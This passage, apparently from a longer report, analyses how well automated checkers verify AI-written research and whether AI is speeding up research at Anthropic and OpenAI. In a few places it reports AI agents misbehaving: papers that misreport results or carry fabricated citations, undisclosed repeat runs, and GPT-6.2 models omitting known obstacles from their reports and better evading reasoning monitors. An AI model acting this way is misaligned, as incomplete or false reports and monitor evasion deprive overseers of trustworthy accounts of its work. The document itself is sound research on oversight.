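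Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, uses the term "verification gap" for the distance between scientific output and people's ability to check it. She estimates that the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years if agents' abilities keep doubling every four to seven months and people's capacity to check stays the same. But her calculation doubles the length of task an agent can complete, not the amount of work it produces, so the figures are little more than a warning. They also leave out checking by models. If models can check well, the human share of research could shrink a great deal even though agents go on making mistakes.

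### From 30% to 99%

The most striking results so far come from economics. Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 papers estimating the effects of government policies. The researchers could not afford to have experts read every paper, so they needed automated checkers and had to know how far to trust them.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, first drew up a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which sorts the errors that a research paper might contain. It covers claims that are either right or wrong, such as a paper's statements that it used US Census data and a particular regression method, and found an effect of 15 percentage points. They then tested 80 checker set-ups on papers with known errors and measured each set-up's recall, which is the share of the errors it found.

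In early 2025, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a checker could find half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with one error each. Recall falls when a paper has several errors, and by September Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had not yet tested every new model on papers with two.

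A checker can also achieve high recall by reporting errors everywhere, so it needs good precision too, meaning that most of the errors it reports are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the precision of an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the precision result and the 99% describe different checkers. The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely leave unread.

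### What a pass is worth

A checker's value depends on how many of the papers it checks are sound. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 950 contain one error each and 50 are sound. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers, 45 of them pass.

| Share of errors found | Flawed papers that pass | Sound papers that pass | Sound share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 665 | 45 | 6% |
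| 83% (one in six missed) | 158 | 45 | 22% |
| 99% | 9.5 on average | 45 | 83% |

Even the checker that misses only one error in six passes more than three flawed papers for every sound one. The last step in the table helps most because it cuts missed errors by a factor of almost 17.

Better agents would write fewer flawed papers, so a larger share of the papers that pass the same checkers would be sound. If only half the papers were flawed, that share would be 56% at 30% recall and 99% at 99% recall. But a high share of flawed papers is realistic for today's agents. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 papers failed on integrity.

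A checker can save a lot of work without being good enough to replace people. If careful validation takes a working day per paper, one person would need about four years to validate all 1,000. At 99% recall, only about 55 papers pass, and one person could validate those in eleven weeks. However, the checker would also reject five sound papers, which nobody would then read.

This assumes that the checker finds every kind of error equally well. Suppose instead that a tenth of the flawed papers contain a kind of error that is missing from the codebook and that the checker never finds. Then about 104 flawed papers pass, and the share of passing papers that are sound falls from 83% to 30%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that their codebook is complete, so errors that nobody has thought to list could matter more than the 1% of familiar errors that the checker misses.

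The drop in recall on papers with several errors matters less if the laboratory discards every paper the checker flags. Suppose a paper has three errors and the checker has an independent 80% chance of finding each. It will flag the paper 99% of the time but find all three errors only 51% of the time. An agent that corrects only the errors reported to it would often submit a paper that still contains errors.

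### Planted errors and real ones

Other tests have found lower recall. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and their best set-up found 71.6% of the errors.

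Codex 5.6 Sol is newer than the models in either study, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of errors could explain the rest. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set right away, so he had to make the errors subtler. Recall therefore depends on the set of errors as well as the checker, and a checker that finds 99% of one set could find 70% of another.

Combining several models helps, but less than it would if each missed different errors. Litvak's general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, nine systems with their scores would almost certainly have found all 100. Adding the commercial tools brought the total to 93.

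In all seven remaining cases, Litvak had deleted something instead of changing it. He removed from one paper the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing. This gap is worrying because research agents tend to leave things out, as Sol did with its undisclosed repeat runs in InnovationEval, and the text of a paper with such an omission may contain no errors.

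Errors that authors make by accident may also be harder to find than ones that a researcher plants. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of two AI checkers on 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. Even with eight attempts per paper, both missed roughly 40% of the known errors, and they reported several others per paper that matched no known error. Some of those may have been real but unnoticed mistakes. Mathematics is also harder to check than the wording of a policy paper, so the result doesn't contradict CRED, but it is a reason not to assume that the 99% figure applies elsewhere.

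A checker's accuracy can fall sharply between two batches of similar material. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), researchers used a program to decide whether citations written by language models were real. In a validation study, a second check disagreed with the program on 4.3% of the citations it had passed. When the researchers checked 20 passed citations from a new batch by hand, 8 were fabricated. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the fabrication rate is 22%.

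### Reading the paper or checking the records

Checkers that see an agent's files can catch omissions and false claims that are invisible in the text of its paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reviews made with and without access to those files. They had three agents write 39 papers each on computer science topics such as operating systems and computer vision. An automated reviewer scored the papers from the text alone, on ICLR's 0 to 10 scale. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, the researchers inspected all 117 papers and their files themselves.

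| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their records | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the text, they scored Claude Code's papers about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 and half a point higher than Codex's papers. Yet Claude Code's papers were six times as likely as Codex's to misreport results or methods. Once the reviewers could also see the code and logs, the gap between the two agents' scores shrank to less than a tenth of a point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would have met the standard of a leading conference.

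The two reviews also used different models and instructions, so the extra files are not the only reason the scores fell. To isolate the effect of the files, the same reviewer would have to score each paper with and without them. The automated auditor in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* also did much better once it could read the logs and code.

The text-only reviewer was also poor at telling good human-written papers from bad ones. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. The human gap is partly due to those scores having helped decide which papers were accepted. Even so, a gap of 0.25 points is too small for selecting papers, because scores within each group typically vary by more than half a point.

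Even with access to the files, the agents were not good judges of a study's value. Like the text-only reviewer, they credited papers for reporting negative results honestly, which the human inspectors did not count as a strength. Many of Codex's papers were honest reports of experiments too small to show much. A checker that compares claims with records would rightly pass them, but a laboratory would learn little from them.

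### Finding an error and judging a result

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at judgement in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three models from late 2025 review the same manuscripts. The models could read the supplementary files and run the code. One AI reviewer reported that a paper's software would crash on a certain kind of matrix, after reproducing the crash itself.

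Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewers. About 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of the humans'. GPT-5.2 still did better overall because its correct criticisms were more often about something important. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. This may have helped the AI reviewers by giving them a reason to leave out trivial points, though Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap.

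Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism much more often than two human reviewers did, in 21% of comparisons against 3%. Together, the three AI reviewers raised fewer than half of the human reviewers' points, though about a quarter of the points the AI reviewers made were new. Most of their mistakes came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of long documents or exaggerating minor problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should work alongside people and not replace them.

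The scientists' disagreements show why judgement is harder to automate than error-finding. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on whether it was important. Part of the gap exists because importance had three possible ratings and correctness only two, but the gap remains large after correcting for chance agreement. A developer can train a checker to find errors by planting them and rewarding the checker when it finds them. Developers have no similarly reliable labels for importance if the experts who would provide them disagree so often.

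The scientists rated the importance of criticisms, but self-improvement depends on the harder judgement of whether a result is important enough for a laboratory to use in its next model. Nguyen and colleagues report that AI reviews of conference papers track citations and acceptance decisions well. But citations reflect what other researchers found interesting, which may have little to do with what improves a frontier model.

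### Who does the checking, and what it costs

Some companies have already moved much of their checking from people to AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

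By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly: the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

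The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before. Human checking therefore did not limit output much, and the company seems to have done less of it without harm. But He and colleagues warn that a count of undone changes misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Errors are also harder to catch in research than in software, because users usually notice a broken program, whereas a false finding can go unnoticed until an expensive training run fails to benefit from it.

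Open-source projects seem to show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments that were recorded. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in more than 2,000 open-source projects run by AI developers and other organisations working on AI, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

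**False alarms.** An automated checker can also create work for people. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers. Only 71 of the planted errors were among them, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. OpenAI takes this cost into account in its automated code review. It wants a checker to report the problems that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

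Suppose that catching a real error saves ten hours and a false alarm wastes one hour on top of the time spent verifying it. If a person can verify a possible error in an hour, it is worth reporting whenever it has more than an 18% chance of being real. If verifying it takes eight hours because an experiment has to be rerun, the chance has to be above 82%. A checker could therefore be useful for code but a nuisance for experiments, even if it is right equally often about both.

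Automated checking can use more computing power than the work itself. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studied agents that try to improve themselves as they work through a series of programming tasks. Each agent rewrites its own instructions, skills or control software, but not the underlying model, then tests the changes by rerunning itself on earlier tasks. In three such methods, these tests accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens used for self-improvement. They accounted for roughly half to three-fifths of all tokens, including those used for the tasks themselves.

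Much of this testing was wasted. A simpler agent that only kept a short page of notes on its failures did at least as well on every series of tasks and used about two-thirds fewer tokens. The simpler agent still needed verification, but it could do without extra checking because the benchmark's own tests reliably showed which tasks it had failed. The study doesn't show how much work it takes to check a research paper, which may require more judgement and much less repetition.

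### What a formal proof can replace

Where a formal proof is possible, a person does not need to follow every step, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify them. Lean is equally reliable whether a proof has a hundred lines or a million. Unlike a language-model reviewer, it also stays reliable when agents are trained to pass its checks.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, tried this approach on security software. Under his supervision, a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of code for encryption and secure communication, and a program called GNATprove checked 49,280 conditions that the code had to satisfy. The supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the code by hand. Several critical defects still got through. A proof guarantees only the properties that someone has written down, so it can miss a defect that violates none of them.

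The same limit applies in AI research. The AI Scientist-v2's accepted workshop paper had overlapping training and test sets. Engineers could prove that a program never puts the same record in both sets, but they could not prove that two differently worded records differ in substance, because nobody has a formal definition of that. They also cannot prove that a training method will help a large model, since someone has to run the experiment to find out.

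Formal proof is therefore best suited to the parts of research that are mathematics or exactly specified software. Even if agents worked only on those parts, people would still have to write or approve the specifications. They would also have to confirm that what passed the checker is what they meant to use, as the mismatch between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code shows.

### When people could stop checking

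Mo proposes dividing the work into tiers. Programs would check everything for consistency, people would inspect a random sample along with anything the programs flagged, and experts would fully review the highest-stakes claims. Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter supervision. A laboratory could adopt this now, and the size of the human sample would show how much it trusted the programs.

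To find out whether it could drop that sample entirely, the laboratory would need a test on real work. It could take findings that its automated checkers had passed and randomly assign half of them to human validation as well. It would then build on the accepted findings from both groups and record how often they failed, how much time and computing power each failure wasted, and how many useful findings the human validators had rejected. If the two groups did equally well, human validation would be adding nothing. Comparing the groups is fairer than requiring the automated checkers to be perfect, because people miss errors too. In the study by Kim and colleagues, even the best human reviewers were wrong about 8% of the time.

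The test would have to be large because serious errors may be rare. If a laboratory audits *n* findings and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. It would therefore need about 300 clean audits to show that fewer than one finding in a hundred is seriously wrong, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than one in a thousand is. At a day per audit, 300 audits would take one person more than a year, or a team of ten about six weeks. The laboratory would also have to repeat at least part of the test when its agents changed or moved to a new kind of problem, as the fabricated citations that slipped past a validated program show.

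The ability to judge a finding's importance needs a separate test. The laboratory could ask its checkers and its senior researchers to predict which findings will still help when it trains a much larger model, then compare both sets of predictions with the results. This would replace the experts' disputed opinions with an outcome that everyone can measure. Each answer would require a large training run, but a laboratory already does some of these runs for other reasons, and it could start collecting the predictions with almost no extra work.

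## Is AI research already speeding up despite these weaknesses?

AI research has very probably sped up at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had likely caused most of the speedup. At OpenAI, agents have taken over much more of the daily work, but the company's figures show a far smaller rise in the pace of progress. People still direct the research at both companies, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

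### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and published its findings on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies do give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research.

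Anthropic showed METR an unusual amount of information. According to METR's description, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the material covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, staff surveys, counts of merged code and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

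The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

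Outsiders could not have found this from public models alone. According to The Indian Express, the evidence includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, and no other change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

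An index of general ability may also miss what matters most for self-improvement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses one of the internal models, Model 2, which scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month's progress. But it far outperformed the earlier Mythos Preview on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because it built the model for internal use.

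### Causes other than AI

METR judges that AI likely caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration due to AI is therefore smaller than the total. If the pace doubled and AI caused half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.5 times the original, so AI multiplied it by only 1.33. If AI caused the whole increase, it doubled the pace. Allowing for METR's range as well, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.

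METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Larger training runs had already been raising scores for years, so their growth would have had to speed up to explain the increase in pace.

In that case the research itself may now be more than 1.9 times as fast. The estimates in Cunningham and colleagues' model imply that larger runs and better methods each supplied roughly half of the earlier progress. If that is right and larger runs still contribute at the same rate, better methods must be arriving about 2.8 times as fast for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

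Hiring alone is unlikely to explain the faster pace of research. Suppose doubling research effort doubles the pace, and labour accounts for a third of that effort. To double the pace by hiring, Anthropic would have needed about eight times as many researchers as its earlier growth would have given it. METR had the headcount figures and would have noticed an increase of that size.

**Experiments and spending.** More computing power for experiments is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up, because METR's statement concerns the growth of training compute, and companies also use chips to test ideas. If experiments make up the other two-thirds of research effort, 2.8 times as much computing power for them would be enough to double the pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by Imas and Garicano that suggests much of the speed-up came from faster growth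 in spending and other inputs. The analysis does not establish what share AI caused. The effects of AI and of greater inputs also overlap, because money spent on running agents is both an input and a use of AI.

Naam also points out that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can copy methods others have already shown to work. This explanation will weaken if Anthropic keeps up the faster pace while in the lead.

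A new training method can also have a large effect. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best public scores began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Agents could do very little AI research at the time. A near-doubling in the growth rate of such an index therefore does not by itself show that AI caused the speedup, and METR's attribution depends on its other evidence.

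### The redacted evidence

Most of that evidence is not public. Anthropic could redact anything in METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

METR wrote in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Scripps News reports that METR's team disagreed on some points. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on a question that well-informed people could answer differently after seeing the same records.

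METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current assessment.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. Naam calls the decision irresponsible and contrasts it with OpenAI's publication of detailed internal data.

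McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide how Anthropic improved its training, but a weaker reason to hide the total gains. A competitor that learned how much Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency had risen each quarter would still not know how to raise its own.

Later reports may reveal more. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories, including customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture.

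### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as many lines of code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree.

A simple model shows how an eightfold rise in code could double research. Suppose

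research output = codeᵃ × other work¹⁻ᵃ

where *a* measures how much code matters. If other work stays the same and *a* is one-third, eight times the code doubles the output. If *a* is one-fifth, output rises by only about 50%. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by about 60% even with *a* at one-third.

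In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that gain.

These numbers are hard to take literally. By the bottleneck formula, a twelvefold speed-up of someone's whole job is possible only if the part that AI cannot speed up took less than about 8% of their time before they used AI. People may also be counting work they would not have done without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate such gains accurately.

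A twelvefold gain in labour productivity is still consistent with a doubled pace of research. If labour is a third of research effort, making it 12 times as productive multiplies total effort by about 2.3. The surveys therefore fit METR's estimate, but many other combinations of productivity and labour share would fit it too.

Anthropic also uses an R&D Automation Index to rate how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic did not find full autonomy in any area it measured.

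Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work. A rating model that overrates Claude's contribution would make the score too high, and a new version of the rating model could change the score even if the work itself had not changed. Independent researchers could rate a random sample of the same tasks to see how far their scores differ from the model's.

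Even if the ratings are right, the 26% of work that Claude leads cannot by itself explain a doubling of research speed. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, people working with AI would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.5 times faster. This agrees with METR's view that most of the gain comes from AI helping people.

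Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which Naam describes as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September. After METR's report in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Later that month, however, Naam wrote that the company says it will reach the threshold soon. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

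Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on what the company counts. If the threshold requires AI alone to have doubled the pace, METR's central estimate meets it only if AI caused the entire increase. If AI caused three-quarters of the increase, the multiplier is 1.6, which is too low. A threshold that triggers safety measures should specify how the company will separate AI's contribution from that of chips and staff.

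### What agents do at OpenAI

*The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November update on its agents' daily work, estimates that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates differ greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with figures from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single kinds of task.

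| Type of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each session as a success or failure and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Naam notes that the November update uses a revised method.

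Leaving out uncertain cases could skew the reported rate considerably. If a third of all sessions had no clear outcome, a reported rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. The classifier may also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar reports that apparently complete assignments at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to fix.

The rise since March may also reflect which tasks researchers delegate, as OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026). Suppose a researcher delegates only two kinds of task: monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, although the agents are no better at either. Researchers who trust a new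 model may also give it harder work, which would lower its success rate. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by testing each new model on the same set of old tasks.

Naam draws a gloomier conclusion from the same data by requiring 80% success. By his adjusted estimate, OpenAI's agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents reach 80% grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

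Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR bases it on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, but an expert who knows the codebase can be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, benchmarks still overstate the length of tasks the agents can complete by a factor of three or four.

These agents complete nearly half of the longer tasks but are reliable only on very short ones. Their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so something other than length must make many of the short tasks hard. Success also varies widely between types of work, which suggests that the type of task matters as much as how long it takes.

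**A 46% success rate can save time if people find the failures quickly.** Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At October's success rate of 46%, delegating saves about an hour per task on average, compared with 21 minutes at March's rate of 23%. If briefing and checking take a full hour, delegating would have wasted 19 minutes per task in March but saved 23 minutes in October. A moderate improvement in success can therefore turn an agent that wastes time into one that saves it, which may help explain why usage grew so suddenly.

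By October the median OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times.

### What people still do at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's September report, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also step in when agents run into trouble during a task. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

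For the November update, OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the core ideas behind two models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every idea they named, although models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, post-training and safety staff again credited only people, but some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.

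These accounts are a few people's recollections, and researchers may not notice how much a conversation influenced them, or may prefer to remember an idea as their own. Still, they are evidence from frontier research that a model can contribute to an important idea before it can run a research project. Infobae reports that other researchers complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", which the researchers had to review closely before scaling anything up.

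OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

A team that makes the first trade treats six people with agents as equal to ten without them, which implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain. Its internal models may be better, but they are unlikely to be seven times better, and the form of the question probably explains much of the difference. People may exaggerate when they name a multiple, and they may hesitate to give up colleagues even in a hypothetical question.

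If labour is again a third of research effort and computing power the rest, the headcount answer implies that agents raise total effort by about 19%, and the computing answer implies about 27%. OpenAI's measurements show a similar speed-up. iXBT reports that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

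The match may be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. OpenAI also paused some of its training in the summer, which could have slowed its progress. But the figures make it unwise to assume that Anthropic's doubling is typical of the industry, or that agents doing 11 times as much work produce close to 11 times the progress.

### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

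OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The company rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. Astra is the first model rated "High" in this category that OpenAI has released outside the company.

Infobae describes an internal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This suggests that a good agent is now more useful to an OpenAI researcher than a competent assistant. It does not show that the agent can replace the researcher, and researchers' preferences do not measure how fast research is progressing.

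Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. At least in this case, a model became more useful for AI research while its reports became less complete, as the third view would predict. OpenAI has to do extra checking as a result, and if the checkers miss an omission, it may discover the obstacle only after building on the result.

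### Does the doubling extend to open-ended work?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where the instructions determine what counts as success. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration of 2024 may not have been as large on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. The benchmarks with a long enough history to show an acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics.

If the doubled pace lasted from October 2025 to October 2027, Anthropic's models would make four years of progress, measured at the old rate, on well-specified tasks. On open-ended work, they would make three years of progress if half of the extra progress carried over, and only two if none did. An index built from well-specified tasks would show the same doubling in either case.

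Whether work can be checked automatically does not fully explain agents' success rates at OpenAI. Agents succeed at only a quarter of tasks involving the code that runs models for users, even though engineers can test that code. They do much better at answering technical questions, which often have no automatic check. This may be because a change to a large production system has to meet many requirements at once, while a mostly correct answer can still help the person who asked. Success rates are also a poor measure of value, since one successful change to such a system may save more computing power than hundreds of answered questions.

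The pace of research could double without agents that have good judgement, because people could still do nearly half of the original work. A second doubling, to four times the old pace, would require the human share to fall below a quarter, and a third would require less than an eighth. People can probably hand over half of the work and still make every important research decision, but they could hardly hand over seven-eighths unless agents took on some of those decisions or made them much quicker. Slow progress on open-ended work would therefore hold back the later doublings more than the one that METR has measured.

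### Data that could settle the question

**Computing power needed to reach a fixed score.** A laboratory could train a small model each quarter with its latest methods and record how much computing power the model needs to reach a fixed score. This would measure research output directly, excluding gains from larger training runs. Publishing the figure six months late would reveal little about the methods. An outside auditor would need to confirm that the laboratory had not tuned its methods to the small model, and to repeat the test with a larger model.

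Because of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, each new model starts helping its researchers on a known date. The company could compare how many useful improvements its teams validated in the weeks before and after that date. If AI is causing most of the acceleration, the number should rise after the larger jumps in capability. Two weeks is a short time in research, and validation may take longer, so the company would have to average over several releases. Cunningham and colleagues prefer a randomised trial, which would be stronger evidence.

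**Progress on open-ended questions.** An independent group could run new shadow evaluations of each company's latest model every six months, with the same budget each time. Every round would include an older model, to account for differences in difficulty between rounds, and experts would grade the papers without knowing which model wrote them. This would directly test whether the doubling extends beyond well-specified tasks. Each round would probably need dozens of questions to distinguish a faster trend from luck, and the main requirement would be the experts' time.

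**Discoveries outside the laboratories.** In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records do not depend on any company's index or permission, but they omit the best algorithms, which AI companies keep secret, and a rise in the count may include many trivial discoveries. The records would be most useful for algorithms that outsiders can run, because anyone can measure how much each one improves on the last.

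## How fast are the weaknesses shrinking?

A weakness holds back self-improvement only if it outlasts the other obstacles. Suppose agents could take over AI research at the end of 2027 if their judgement were good enough. Poor judgement that lasted until mid-2028 would delay them by six months. If it lasted until the end of 2035, it would be the main reason people were still in charge, though progress could be fast in the meantime.

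### What the forecasts are about

Published forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research as a whole, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all white-collar work.

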